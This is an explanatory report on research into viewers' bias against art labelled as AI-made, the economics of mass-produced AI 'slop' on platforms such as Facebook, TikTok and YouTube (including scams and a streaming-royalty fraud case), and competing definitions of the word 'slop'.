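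Some of the variation between these studies arises because they divide the gap by different standard deviations. Horton and colleagues divided by the standard deviation of individual viewers' gaps. Applying the same method to the test statistics in the other papers (t divided by the square root of the number of viewers) lowers the Shanghai results to between 0.44 and 0.65 and raises those of Bellaiche and colleagues to 0.22 for liking and 0.82 for worth. With the same method applied throughout, the results vary more with the kind of question people answer than with the country or the year.

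The effect also appears in music and writing. Shank and colleagues (2023), in *AI composer bias*, told listeners that either a person or an AI had composed the music they heard. The label made no difference to how much listeners liked electronic music, but they liked classical excerpts less if they thought an AI had composed them. Electronic music may already sound machine-made, so listeners learn little from the label. Haverals (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by the language model GPT-4, with true labels, swapped labels or none. The labels shifted readers' judgements towards the version labelled as human by 13.7 percentage points.

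An AI label still has an effect when people see it after judging the work. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty is human*, cite an experiment in which people rated an image before learning who made it, then rated it lower once they were told an AI had. A client who finds out after paying is in a similar position. They also reanalysed a poetry experiment and found that telling readers who wrote a poem changed ratings by about as much as the difference in ratings between poems readers guessed were human-written and those they guessed were AI-written.

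### The combined evidence

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025), a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University, averaged the results of experiments on visual art, giving more weight to the more precise studies. The AI label slightly lowered ratings of basic visual qualities such as colour and shape (six studies, 16 effects) and ratings of emotion and liking (27 studies, 94 effects). It moderately lowered ratings of meaning, which included judgements of skill and intention (26 studies, 49 effects). All three effects were statistically significant.

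The results varied more than chance would explain, and de Rooij concluded that the bias is unlikely to be a fixed feature of how people see art. Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* that the bias was stronger among older participants and in online experiments, and weaker in laboratories and galleries. The penalty on meaning was smaller for pictures of recognisable things than for abstract art, but the penalty on emotion was larger. De Rooij told Dolan that in some settings the bias "becomes very weak or nearly disappears".

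De Rooij also criticised the labels, because many researchers describe the AI as an artist working alone. One label that Horton and colleagues used credited a program that "imagines and paints images entirely of its own accord". Nobody sells such a program, and artists who work with generators choose the prompt, discard most results and often retouch the rest. Epstein and colleagues had found with the invented artwork that describing an AI as an artist lowers the credit people give to the human. These experiments therefore probably show how viewers react when told that no person was involved, and the penalty for an accurate label such as "made with the help of AI" may well be smaller.

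Bruen and Jeon (2025), in *What's Behind the Magic?*, ran an experiment that was closer to ordinary artistic practice. They staged a 12-minute performance in which images of petals, waves and stars responded to a live dancer's breathing and position. In one version a technologist designed the images and sounds, and in the other the technologist handed parts of the design to ChatGPT. Each version had one audience that heard about the technology beforehand and one that heard about it only after filling in a survey.

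Audiences of the AI version saw more artistic merit in the visuals if they had not yet been told about the AI, and found them more random if they had. But only 39 people took part across the four performances, including nine in the AI audience that was told afterwards, and there were some technical problems. The audience told about the ordinary technology beforehand also found the visuals more distracting than the audience told afterwards, so some of the difference may come from explaining any technology to people before they watch.

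### Opinions of AI, careers and ethics

Malecki and colleagues also asked everyone about AI and careers in the arts, including a control group of 154 people who saw no picture. They expected that seeing AI art would lead people to credit AI with more of a mind, accept it more readily as an artist, feel more threatened by it and think less of an artistic career. None of these effects was statistically significant. Average agreement that AI can have experiences such as joy stayed close to 1.4 out of 7 whatever people had seen.

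Unexpectedly, people who had seen a picture under a human artist's name viewed artistic careers more favourably than those who had seen nothing (5.89 against 5.47 out of 7), even though an AI had made that picture too. People who liked a picture with an AI label were also readier to accept AI as an artist and saw it as slightly less of a practical threat. That is only a correlation, and those people may have been friendlier to AI from the start. A single picture is also a weak test, because it probably wouldn't change many people's minds about whether their children should go to art school.

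A short explanation of how AI makes the pictures had more effect on people's ethical views. The neuroscientist Ionela Bara describes three experiments with 100 people each in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical* (2026). Bara and colleagues used the image generator DALL-E 3 to make 40 pictures in the style of the Spanish Impressionist Joaquín Sorolla. Half the viewers in the first experiment also read a few sentences explaining that the software learns from a large collection of art images paired with descriptions such as the artist's name, and makes new images from written requests.

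People who read the explanation found the pictures just as attractive as other viewers did but less morally acceptable, especially when someone stood to gain money or acclaim from them. In the second experiment, informed viewers were no more accepting when told that some of the works had been exhibited, sold or praised. In the third, people quickly matched human and AI paintings with words such as "good" and "bad", and showed no strong automatic preference for either.

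The experiments support the claim that a few sentences can change an ethical judgement within one session, which is narrower than Bara's conclusion that people learn moral resistance to AI art over time. The wording may also matter a good deal. This explanation mentioned artists' names twice, which pointed fairly directly to the dispute over training without consent. An equally accurate explanation of how the software removes noise from random speckle might not have changed anyone's ethical judgement.

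### Why the label matters

If people mark down AI art because it seems too easy, the label should lower their estimates of the work involved, and they should give better ratings to art that seems to take a machine more work. Both predictions hold up fairly well. In Horton and colleagues' last experiment, the AI label cut viewers' estimates of production time by 77% and of monetary value by 62%. In 2018, Chamberlain and colleagues found that people were less biased against computer art after watching videos of robots physically making it.

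Zhang and colleagues tested effort more directly by inventing a program called SuperPainter. They told 60 students that it had taken four years and 500 million yuan to develop and spent 30 to 40 minutes on each picture. The students rated paintings credited to SuperPainter above those credited to an ordinary AI for creativity, aesthetic value and delicacy, but did not like them significantly more. Paintings with human names still came first. The story about SuperPainter also implies that it is a better program, so effort may not fully explain its higher ratings.

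Bellaiche and colleagues asked viewers how much effort, emotion, story and personal meaning they saw in each painting. After the researchers adjusted for these ratings, viewers no longer liked paintings labelled as human-made more overall. They liked AI-labelled paintings more, except where they saw the most effort. The AI label may work by making people see less of these qualities in a painting, but viewers gave all their ratings after reading the label, and someone who dislikes AI may well mark down effort, emotion and beauty together.

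Another explanation is that people look for someone behind a work who felt something and meant to convey it, much as Tolstoy required. If so, an AI label should lower people's judgements of a work's meaning most and its colour least, and de Rooij's averages broadly agree. The label should also have little effect where nobody expects feeling. When Zhang and colleagues gave 102 students 60 suggested uses for new materials, such as making belts from a flexible resin, crediting an AI made no significant difference to how novel or useful the ideas seemed. But only about half the students saw labels, so the study could have missed a small effect, and the statistical evidence against any effect on novelty was weak. However, Chen and colleagues cite research in which AI labels made news headlines seem less credible, even though few people read headlines to share the author's feelings.

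Zhang and colleagues tried to change how much students attended to emotion by telling some to focus on a painting's story and feeling and others to focus on its technique, but the two groups reported paying about the same attention to emotion. Both groups attended more to emotion when the label named a person. In a statistical analysis, this attention accounted for part of the difference in ratings, but the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so the result is better treated as suggestive.

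In a 2012 experiment that Bellaiche and colleagues describe, Newman and Bloom found that people preferred works they took for originals to identical ones they took for forgeries. A lack of effort or of a mind does not easily explain this preference, because a forger has a mind and may work very hard. People seem to care where a work came from, and AI may be one of several origins they dislike.

Millet, Buehler and colleagues argue in *Defending humankind* (2023) that AI art threatens people's belief that humans are unique, and that people protect this belief by thinking less of the art. In four experiments with 1,708 people, the same work seemed less creative and less awe-inspiring when it was labeled as AI-made. These effects were stronger among people who believed only humans can be creative, as the theory predicts. But those people might rate AI art lower simply because they consider AI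 uncreative, even if they don't feel threatened.

Zhang and colleagues tried to create the threat in an experiment. They told 120 students that an illustration company was considering an AI model, and had them choose between pairs of paintings, one by the company's employees and one by the AI. Some students heard that the model would make the artists' jobs easier, and others that it would replace many of the artists. The second group chose the AI's paintings significantly less often (d = 1.26 for preference). But these students believed that their choices might lead to people losing their jobs, so they may have chosen the employees' paintings to protect the artists, without seeing the paintings any differently.

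The evidence from Malecki and colleagues fits the threat theory less well, since viewers appreciated the AI's picture less without feeling more threatened by AI. Haverals also gave the literary task to 13 AI models, and the labels shifted their judgements towards the text labelled as human by 34.3 percentage points, about two and a half times the shift in people. Haverals suggests that the models picked up the bias from human culture during training. Wounded pride is unlikely to explain a language model's ratings, and some human viewers may also be repeating what they have heard about AI art.

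Moral disapproval seems the least likely main cause of the lower aesthetic ratings. Horton and colleagues found the effect in 2017 and 2018, years before artists' complaints about AI training became widely known. In Bara's first experiment, viewers' ethical objections grew, but they found the pictures just as appealing. Disapproval may still determine whether people buy or share a picture, but none of these ratings measure that.

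In most of these experiments, the AI label lowers the monetary value people assign to a work more than it lowers their liking for it. This difference may not need a special psychological explanation, because a generated picture is cheap to replace. A buyer who likes the picture just as much but offers half the money may be making a reasonable guess about supply. Many of the papers call the whole gap a bias, but that assumes a work's value lies entirely in how it looks, and collectors have never behaved as if it did.

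### Familiarity and reversal

Some people show no bias against art labelled as AI-made, and a few prefer it. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the advantage of the human label was smaller among viewers with more positive attitudes towards AI, and that the most enthusiastic viewers liked paintings better under the AI label. Attitudes also predicted the size of the bias in Shanghai. Horton and colleagues, by contrast, found that people rated AI art lower regardless of how they felt about AI in general. The studies used different questionnaires and pictures, which may explain the different results.

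De Rooij thinks the resistance may be temporary, as it was with photography, and the weaker bias among young participants somewhat supports that idea. Other results count against it. Bellaiche and colleagues found no significant link between age and the size of the gap in their first study. The students in Shanghai showed a moderate bias even though they were about 21 on average and sat in a laboratory, both of which should weaken the bias according to the meta-analysis. Malecki and colleagues found that previous experience with generative AI made no difference.

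The size of the effect has not obviously changed over time either. It was about half a standard deviation in the 2017 experiment and about the same for the Midjourney pictures in the 2025 paper. The pictures, questions and participants were different, which could hide a real decline or rise. To detect a change, researchers would need to show the same works to similar groups several years apart. De Rooij has funding from the Dutch Research Council to test the bias in galleries and museums, with AI presented as artists use it, and expected the first results in late 2026.

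## 2024: who mass-produces AI content and what it pays

In early 2024, many Facebook users saw unlabeled AI-generated pictures. The best known showed "Shrimp Jesus", a Christ whose body merged with a crustacean's. The pictures went viral repeatedly, and people on other sites shared them mainly to ask what was happening on Facebook. The technology news site 404 Media reported that hundreds of pages were posting AI-generated spam dozens of times a day, and that Facebook's recommendation system was rewarding them. Most of the people behind the pages seem to have wanted money, and Facebook was paying some of them.

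### The pages behind Shrimp Jesus

In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated pictures. The median page had 81,000 followers in April 2024, and together the pictures had reached people hundreds of millions of times. An AI-generated picture of a kitchen was among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views.

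Religious pictures were a small part of this. Pictures of Jesus appeared on 13 pages, compared with 43 for houses and cabins and 28 for children. Many captions asked for praise. One, "Made it with my own hands," appeared with generated people and their wood carvings, and also with a picture of crabs worshipping a crab Jesus, which got 209,000 reactions. Some commenters warned that the pictures were fake, but many apparently thought they were real and, for example, congratulated a generated child on a painting.

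DiResta and Goldstein sorted the pages by purpose. Spam pages frequently posted low-effort material and either lured people to outside websites or gained followers in suspicious ways. Scam pages sold nonexistent products, lied about who ran the page, or had been stolen or traded. The remaining pages posted large numbers of unlabelled AI pictures but showed no clear sign of manipulation. One page belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers until December 2023, when someone renamed it "Life Nature" and filled it with AI-generated and borrowed pictures. It gained some 300,000 followers in a week, and the band's booking agent said a hacker had taken it.

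The numbers cover only these 125 pages, not Facebook as a whole. The researchers found pages by searching for repeated captions, checking related pages and watching their own feeds, and they recognised AI pictures partly by mistakes such as a third hand. In an earlier draft, DiResta and Goldstein acknowledged that this method is more likely to catch careless pages. They did not interview anyone who ran the pages, so they had to infer their aims from the posts.

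### From prompt to payment

One prompt in circulation that year asked for an old woman celebrating her 104th birthday with a cake, her family and a realistic Jesus. People usually got the idea for such a picture from one that had already done well for someone else. *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* (Koebler, 2024) describes a Hindi YouTube video in which an instructor named Gyan Abhishek scrolls through popular pages and explains which pictures draw the most likes, including a starving old man covered in bugs and a house shaped like a mushroom. Other people sold guides online or shared lists of ready-made prompts on Telegram.

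The producer then pastes the prompt into an image generator. The one in Abhishek's video has a free plan, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2024), so the producer can make a picture without paying, in little more than a minute. The producer posts it with a caption that asks for a blessing or birthday wishes, often on a page that already has followers.

After that, the result depends largely on Facebook, which can show the post to people who don't follow any such page. Posts from sources that users didn't follow rose from 8% of main-feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. In spring 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, said the recommendation system delivered about 30% of posts in the feed, according to 404 Media. DiResta and Goldstein suspect the system favours these pictures because people react to them. Their own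 feeds filled with AI pictures after they clicked on a few for research.

If enough people react, the producer can earn money in several ways. In 2024 Facebook invited some accounts into a bonus programme that paid for popular posts. A producer without an invitation could put a link to a website in the first comment and earn advertising revenue when people followed it. A scammer could use the birthday picture to gather an audience, then offer those people goods that did not exist. A page could also fail, as one did when Koebler tested prompts from the tutorials.

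Platforms had strengthened the incentive by sharing revenue with creators who attract viewers. In 2024 Facebook combined several schemes into one programme covering videos, photographs and text (Cinque, 2026, *Why Meta is paying for controversial content*). It paid creators of all kinds nearly $3 billion in 2025. Meta still chooses whom to invite and does not disclose how it calculates each payment. YouTube pays creators 55% of net advertising revenue from ordinary videos and 45% from Shorts, its short videos. TikTok pays for original videos of at least a minute once they have 1,000 eligible views. According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), it also requires 100,000 views in the past 30 days.

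### What producers earn

Abhishek told his viewers that Facebook paid $100 for 1,000 likes and that a picture with 700 likes must have earned $100 already, though at his own rate it would have earned $70. Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era*, which summarises Koebler's investigation, reports that some posts made a few cents and others hundreds of dollars. One producer showed a podcast host his earnings page, which listed $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves. The host remarked that people do not make that much in a month. Abhishek also pointed out that advertisers pay more to reach Americans, so a producer in India can earn at American rates while paying Indian living costs.

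New York magazine's *Drowning in Slop* (2024) described "a thriving underground economy" and began with the AI-written stories that had swamped *Clarkesworld*. Neil Clarke recalled that a typical one opened in "the year 2250-something", with the environment collapsing and three scientists ready to save everyone. Like the birthday pictures, the stories followed a formula that took very little work to repeat.

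Tang and Wikström, two researchers at Queensland University of Technology, studied producers in China. One producer, Xiaonan, started making AI content after an internet company laid him off. He ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers, and told viewers of a live tutorial that he had made more than $5,500 from TikTok in July 2024. He also sold lessons, many of them to housewives, students and unemployed people, so reporting a high income helped his business.

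The ADM+S Centre's *Behind “AI slop”* (2026) reports on fieldwork that Tang, Wikström and two colleagues did between 2023 and 2025. Some producers said they earned 2,700 to 7,000 Australian dollars a month, and a typical producer could make more than 50 videos a week. If the producers with those earnings worked at that rate, they made roughly 12 to 32 Australian dollars per video. But the average small producer Tang interviewed had a day job and spent two or three hours a night on AI videos, according to a Washington Post article that Slashdot quotes.

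Individual creators can earn much more. FlowingData (2025) quotes the same Washington Post article on a man in Arizona whose AI-generated kangaroo at an airport went viral, and who said he had made $15,000 in commissions in three months. A student in the Philippines told MPR News (2025) that his AI kitten videos had earned him more than a year's pay in the kind of job he expected after graduating. *Content Creator's AI-Generated Facebook Posts Rake In $10K-Plus A Month* (Michelle, 2026) profiles a man in Mississippi who uses AI to help write fictional posts that provoke outrage.

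The work can also resemble piecework. *Can You Get Rich Quick Off A.I. Slop?*, a New York Times investigation (Whang, 2026), describes a company called Affiliate Network that wanted people to open anonymous accounts and post AI videos every day. The company asked for no qualifications and paid about $2 per thousand views. At that rate, earning $3,000 a month would take 1.5 million views.

Nearly all these figures come from people who succeeded, and several of them had something to sell. Reporters rarely hear from people who earned almost nothing and quit. Platforms keep individual earnings private, so outsiders can't tell what share of producers earn little. The posts that made only cents, the producers' day jobs and Koebler's failed page all suggest that most do.

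### When bulk posting is worthwhile

A producer can work out whether to keep posting without knowing which picture will succeed. If a post costs c and has probability p of earning r, it brings in p × r on average, so posting in bulk is profitable when p × r is greater than c.

The $431 from the leaf train can serve as r, though a sum someone shows off on a podcast is probably well above the usual payment. The wage and the success rates that follow are illustrative. If a producer values an hour's work at $3, a picture that takes one minute costs five cents, and posting pays as long as more than one picture in about 8,600 succeeds.

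Producers who spend longer on each video need a higher success rate to make money. 404 Media's *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack* quotes marketing emails from Daniel Bitton, a 17-year-old who tells people to mass-produce short AI videos while others spend five or six hours on one "perfect" video. At the same wage of $3 an hour, five and a half hours of work costs $16.50, and it pays only if at least one video in 26 succeeds.

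Careful work should succeed more often than a quick post. Suppose the chances are 1 in 10 for careful work and 1 in 1,000 for a quick post. The table compares three ways of spending the same five and a half hours.

| Method | Time per post | Posts | Expected successes | Expected income | After $16.50 for time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 5.5 hours | 1 | 0.1 | $43 | $27 gain |
| Quick posts by hand | 30 minutes | 11 | 0.011 | $5 | $12 loss |
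| Quick posts with a generator | 1 minute | 330 | 0.33 | $142 | $126 gain |

Quick posts differ between the second and last rows only in their cost, c, which falls from $1.50 to five cents, enough to change the best strategy. Quick posting starts to cover its costs when a post takes less than 8.6 minutes, and overtakes careful work at 3.3 minutes. In general, a producer with limited time or money should choose the method with the highest p × r ÷ c, the expected income per dollar spent. The table uses the same income per success for both methods, but a good video may also attract subscribers who come back, which would favour careful work.

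The Chinese producers worked in much this way. They copied formats that had already gone viral, tested variations and quickly dropped the failures. The researchers call the results "disposable experiments". Testing raises p at little extra cost. One surviving format, animals doing a "motorbike dance", has drawn tens of millions of views.

Video costs more to make than pictures, but it is getting cheaper too. The Next Web's *China built the AI content factory that Silicon Valley imagined* puts the cost of AI-generated micro-dramas (serials with very short episodes) at a tenth of live action. If a hit earns as much as before, a studio can break even with a tenth of its former hit rate.

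A method that makes money on average can still leave most people with nothing. Someone who posts 20 pictures a day for 30 days, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding, spends $30 worth of time and earns $259 on average. But the chance that none of the 600 pictures succeeds is about 55%.

The odds would probably also get worse as more people joined in. Xiaonan said he earned from a "productivity gap", meaning he produced far more than people who did not use AI, and his own students are helping to close that gap. Since viewers' attention is limited, extra posts should lower everyone's p until the average return is not much above the cost. Cheaper tools may therefore lead to many more posts without making the typical producer much richer.

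### Websites, royalties, politics and publicity

Some producers run their own websites for advertising revenue instead of relying on creator payments. Nagornov, Geles and Bader, who work for DoubleVerify, a company that helps advertisers avoid fraud, describe a network of more than 200 such sites in *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (2026). They named the network AutoBait. Each site looked like an independent lifestyle blog, but all carried the same AI-generated articles and pictures. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) reported that the operators had left their prompts exposed in the sites' code.

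According to BestMediaInfo, a slideshow article cost AutoBait less than $2.25 and could run to 56 slides with up to eight banners on each, or 448 in all. The banners also refreshed every few seconds. At an illustrative rate of $1 per thousand banners, about five readers who clicked through to the end would cover the cost of such an article. Most readers presumably give up sooner, and attracting them may cost more than the article did. According to Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*, a separate group of networks draws visitors with advertisements for AI "girlfriends", and DoubleVerify estimated one network's revenue in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

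In September 2024, federal prosecutors in New York charged Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, in the largest known fraud of this kind in music. They said that, starting in 2017, he had used automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs billions of times and had collected more than $10 million in royalties. Streaming services generally divide a pool of money according to plays, so anyone who fakes plays takes money from other musicians.

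According to the indictment, Smith calculated that his 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays in all, which at half a cent each came to about $1.2 million a year. He needed a huge catalogue because a billion plays of one unknown song would have attracted attention, while a few thousand plays of each song might not. Using his own accounts to play the songs removed most of the uncertainty from p. In March 2026, Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit about $8.1 million.

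Much political slop seems to come from people who want views and have no stake in the politics. 404 Media's *Absurd AI Slop About How Elon Musk Will Fix America Is Megaviral* reported that some of the most popular posts on Facebook before the 2024 US election were inspirational AI-generated pictures of Elon Musk by people in other countries. In one, a page called "Easy Recipes" announced that Musk was selling a tiny house for $6,789. Cinque mentions "meme factories" in Indonesia, India and China that post to groups supporting the Australian party One Nation without really knowing who its leader is.

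These posts can misinform people, whatever the motive behind them. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that used artificial presenters and machine-written scripts to cover the war in Ukraine. One of its channels claimed in January 2026 that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv. Docot (2026) complains in *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program* that fact-checkers catch up with AI-generated disinformation only after its makers have earned their money. Politicians also use AI-generated pictures for attention alone. In August 2024, Donald Trump posted several images, at least some of them AI-generated, that suggested Taylor Swift and her fans supported him.

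Small businesses can use AI image generators as a cheap substitute for a photographer or an illustrator. Many do so harmlessly, but the generators also make it easy to advertise something a business can't afford to build. In February 2024 the organisers of "Willy's Chocolate Experience" in Glasgow advertised it with AI-generated pictures of a land of sweets and charged up to £35 a ticket. Families arrived at a sparsely decorated warehouse, some of them called the police, and the organisers closed the event on its first day.

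### The platforms' defence

Platforms generally defend themselves by saying that they rank posts by how much people are likely to care about them, whether a person or a machine made them. Meta told 404 Media that it encourages people to use AI tools for "high-quality content" within its rules, and that it acts against fake engagement "whether they use AI or not". It similarly told DiResta and Goldstein that it had taken action against pages in their study for inauthentic behaviour and demoted clickbait websites. Both measures addressed the operators' conduct rather than their use of AI. TikTok bans misleading material that may cause significant harm, but Tang and Wikström noted in 2024 that the ban did not cover ordinary AI-generated content.

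This position has considerable merit. People who like looking at mushroom houses have as much claim to them as others have to football clips. A ban on AI would also affect people who use it carefully, and platforms would have to enforce it with detection tools that make mistakes.

Engagement is harder to defend as a measure of what people want, since a birthday wish for a nonexistent 104-year-old counts the same as any other comment. Even a long view may mean very little, as Adavia Davis, a 22-year-old with a largely automated network of YouTube channels, told Fortune (2025) that his viewers are often asleep. Koebler also told MPR News that the volume of such material makes it hard for artists and photographers who work without AI to get noticed. Ranking content by each viewer's reactions does nothing to prevent this.

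The defence is weakest on payment. Cinque points out that leaving a post online, recommending it and paying for it are separate decisions. A platform might reasonably leave the birthday picture up, and even recommend it to people who like such pictures, without paying whoever posted it. YouTube has since moved in this direction. It allows AI-generated videos but refuses to pay for some of them, McClure (2026) reports in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*.

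## What the word slop means and who disputes it

People disagree about what counts as slop, so a platform that refuses to pay for it must first define it. Some judge the picture itself, others judge how little work went into it, and others object to the way it reached them. Some people may call a carefully edited film made with a generator slop while others don't.

### From pig feed to the dictionary

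Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) dates "slop" to the 1700s, when it meant soft mud. In the 1800s it came to mean food waste and then rubbish in general. The word may have been used for pig feed even earlier. Language Log's *Ask LLOG* quotes a 1747 essay, written as if by pigs, that complains about the "nauseous Slop" they get from brewers and distillers instead of peas and beans. In 1897 a book reviewer applied the word to writing, accusing Americans of reading slop whenever they were not reading what London approved of.

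The online slang probably comes from "goyslop", an antisemitic term that users of the forum 4chan coined in 2016 for cheap processed food that Jews supposedly promoted to everyone else. They later applied it to entertainment. In *What is "slop," exactly?*, the journalist Max Read describes how the word lost these overtones and came to mean any online content that took little effort and barely entertained. Know Your Meme's *Slop* compares it to "second monitor content", the videos people leave running while they eat or do chores. Slop in this sense didn't have to be made with AI, and people still talk about "Netflix slop" or "fantasyslop", meaning interchangeable fantasy novels.

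The AI sense of "slop" took hold in 2024. O'Toole (2024), in *Word*, found a *Rolling Stone* writer using "AI-generated slop" that January. On May 7 an X user called deepfates wrote that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, just as "spam" had for unwanted email. The next day Simon Willison (2024) took up the comparison in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*. He wrote that not all AI-generated content is slop, but that the word is perfect for anything "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". His example was an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists.

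Willison often uses language models and wanted a name for the bad manners of sharing their output without checking it. He doesn't claim to have invented the term, and says in The Star's *First came spam. Now, with AI, we've got slop* (2024) that he may have been "quite late to the party".

Dictionary editors gradually moved away from defining slop by how people share it. Oxford's 2024 shortlist, reproduced in *Voting opens for Oxford Word of the Year 2024* (Willison, 2024), still mentioned content shared in an "indiscriminate or intrusive way", alongside low quality and inaccuracy. Slop lost to "brain rot" that year. Merriam-Webster made it word of the year in December 2025 and defined it as low-quality digital content that people make with AI, usually in quantity, a definition that doesn't depend on whether anyone asked for the content.

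On December 1, 2026, Oxford University Press named "slopaganda", a word derived from "slop", its Word of the Year. *Slopaganda is the Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) defines it as low-quality propaganda that people make with generative AI and distribute widely online. The word dates from the 1920s, when it meant something badly made or thoughtless. Its use rose by 1,300% in a year, though the use of a rare word can multiply quickly. Casper Grathwohl, the president of Oxford Languages, distinguishes slopaganda from deepfakes and fake news, which are meant to deceive. Slopaganda is often openly absurd, as with a picture of armed Canada geese marching on Lake Ontario, and may influence people who know it is fake.

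### Scholars' definitions

Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026), in *Why Slop Matters*, doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line around slop. They offer three features that most examples share, much as members of a family tend to look alike:

- Superficial competence means that the output seems to have taken skill but lacks substance, craft or an intention to communicate. Shrimp Jesus is photorealistic, and an AI-written memo has good grammar.
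- Asymmetric effort means that the output took far less work than it would have taken without AI. The maker may still have tried many prompts or used the result in a larger industrial process.
- Mass producibility means that people can turn out such material in bulk for a mass audience, even if they intend each item for one person.

They also describe three ways slop varies. It can have more or less instrumental utility, since a generated memo serves a practical purpose and a generated talking cat usually doesn't. It can be personal, as when a video shows someone the viewer knows. It can also be surreal, exaggerating familiar images until they become ludicrous.

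Jessica Silbey and Woodrow Hartzog, law professors at Boston University, want a definition that policymakers can use. In the passage that Solove quotes, they define slop as generative AI output that takes little effort to produce, burdens its recipients more than its sender, and tends to degrade a "cultural domain" such as research or creative work. Slop can do this by burying better work, encouraging shortcuts that erode trust, or introducing errors. Output can meet each condition to varying degrees, so some output is sloppier than other output.

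Silbey and Hartzog deliberately leave quality out of their definition of slop. ComplexDiscovery's *Law professors propose a three-part test for what counts as AI slop* (2026) explains that a quality test would label every clumsy first draft slop and miss a polished report that nobody vouches for. An automatic earthquake alert takes little effort and leaves the public to deal with any mistakes, but it isn't slop by their definition because it improves what people know.

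ComplexDiscovery illustrates the burden on recipients with curl, a software project that paid rewards for reports of security flaws. More than 15% of reports used to be genuine, but the share fell below 5% in 2025, so the team had to check more than 20 reports to find each real flaw, up from fewer than seven. It stopped paying rewards in January 2026. The project's founder blamed AI but had not counted AI-written reports separately from those that were just bad. Neil Clarke had the same trouble with stories sent to *Clarkesworld*.

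Max Read doesn't think slop has to involve AI. He suggests that slop is anything its makers have optimised so fully for easy production, sale and consumption that it loses any individual character. He acknowledges a weakness in this definition, since hammers are also much the same and nobody minds.

### Marking slop in text

If slop is a quality of the work itself, people who examine the same work should largely agree on whether it is slop. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues tested this with writing in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025). They first asked 19 experts in fields such as journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. Irrelevance came up most often, in nine answers, followed by factual errors and repetition, in seven each. The researchers then reduced the answers to seven faults that an editor can mark.

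Three professional copy-editors then read the same 45 news articles, some written by people and others by AI models, and 10 short answers to search queries. They first decided whether each text was slop overall, then marked its faulty passages.

On average they called 36% of the texts slop. Two editors who did that at random would agree about 54% of the time, because both would say yes to 13% of the texts and no to 41%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for such luck:

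kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The three pairs of editors scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa can look too low when one answer is much less common than the other, so the researchers also used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. The pairs still scored only 0.07, 0.16 and 0.21, although they agreed more on the news articles alone.

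The editors agreed much better about where the problems were. Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with passages that the other had marked. Their agreement on the type of fault depends on the statistic:

| Fault | What the editors looked for | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Errors and invented claims | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Bias | A slant, or no point of view where the text needs one | 0.15 | 0.73 |
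| Density | Too little content for the length | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Coherence | Poor organisation | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Relevance | Material that strays from the task | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Tone | Unnatural, wordy or needlessly complex language | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Structure | Repetition and stock sentence patterns | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Shaib and colleagues consider the first four reliable because their AC1 is above 0.5. That may be too generous, because editors can score well on AC1 for an uncommon fault largely by agreeing that most texts don't have it, and none of the seven scores well on kappa. It is safer to conclude that editors can often point to the same bad passage without agreeing on what is wrong with it or whether the whole text is slop. They can also find these faults in human writing, as the researchers show with a marked-up news article written by a person.

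### Three test cases

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to three particular works. The first is a picture of a nonexistent woman's 104th birthday, from a page that posts dozens like it every day. The second is a joke video of a father dancing in his underwear, which his child made with AI and showed to a few friends. The third is a short film that people buy tickets to see, made from generated shots that a director spent months selecting and editing.

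| Definition | Birthday picture | Joke video | Edited film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willison: unrequested and unreviewed | Usually slop | Not slop | Not slop |
| Merriam-Webster: low quality, usually in quantity | Slop, if it looks poor | Slop, if it looks poor | Slop only if the film is bad |
| Kommers and colleagues: superficial competence, asymmetric effort, mass producibility | Slop | Partly | Partly |
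| Silbey and Hartzog: little exertion, burden on recipients, degraded domain | Slop | Hardly | Not slop |
| Max Read: optimised until it has no character | Slop | Not slop | Slop only if formulaic |

Willison's test is hard to apply even to the birthday picture. A producer who generates 50 versions and posts the most touching one has reviewed them, though hardly in the way Willison meant. Nobody asks for any particular post in a recommended feed, so "unrequested" also describes a stranger's real holiday photographs. The test works better for emails and magazine submissions than for Facebook.

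The joke video took almost no effort, and anyone could make thousands like it, which fits two of the features that Kommers and colleagues list. But the child has something to communicate, and the joke depends on who the father is. The film also shows asymmetric effort, because even with months of editing, it took the director much less work than shooting the same scenes with actors and sets. Silbey and Hartzog would not call the film slop, because they consider how much care the maker took, not how much effort AI saved.

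### Does slop meet a demand?

The joke video became the centre of an academic argument. Kommers and colleagues believe that people want more content than humans can supply, because many have tastes too unusual for anyone to serve at a profit. A work is worth making when its total value to viewers exceeds its cost. A comic video worth $2 to each viewer would need more than 250 viewers if it cost $500 to film, but only one if it cost 50 cents to generate.

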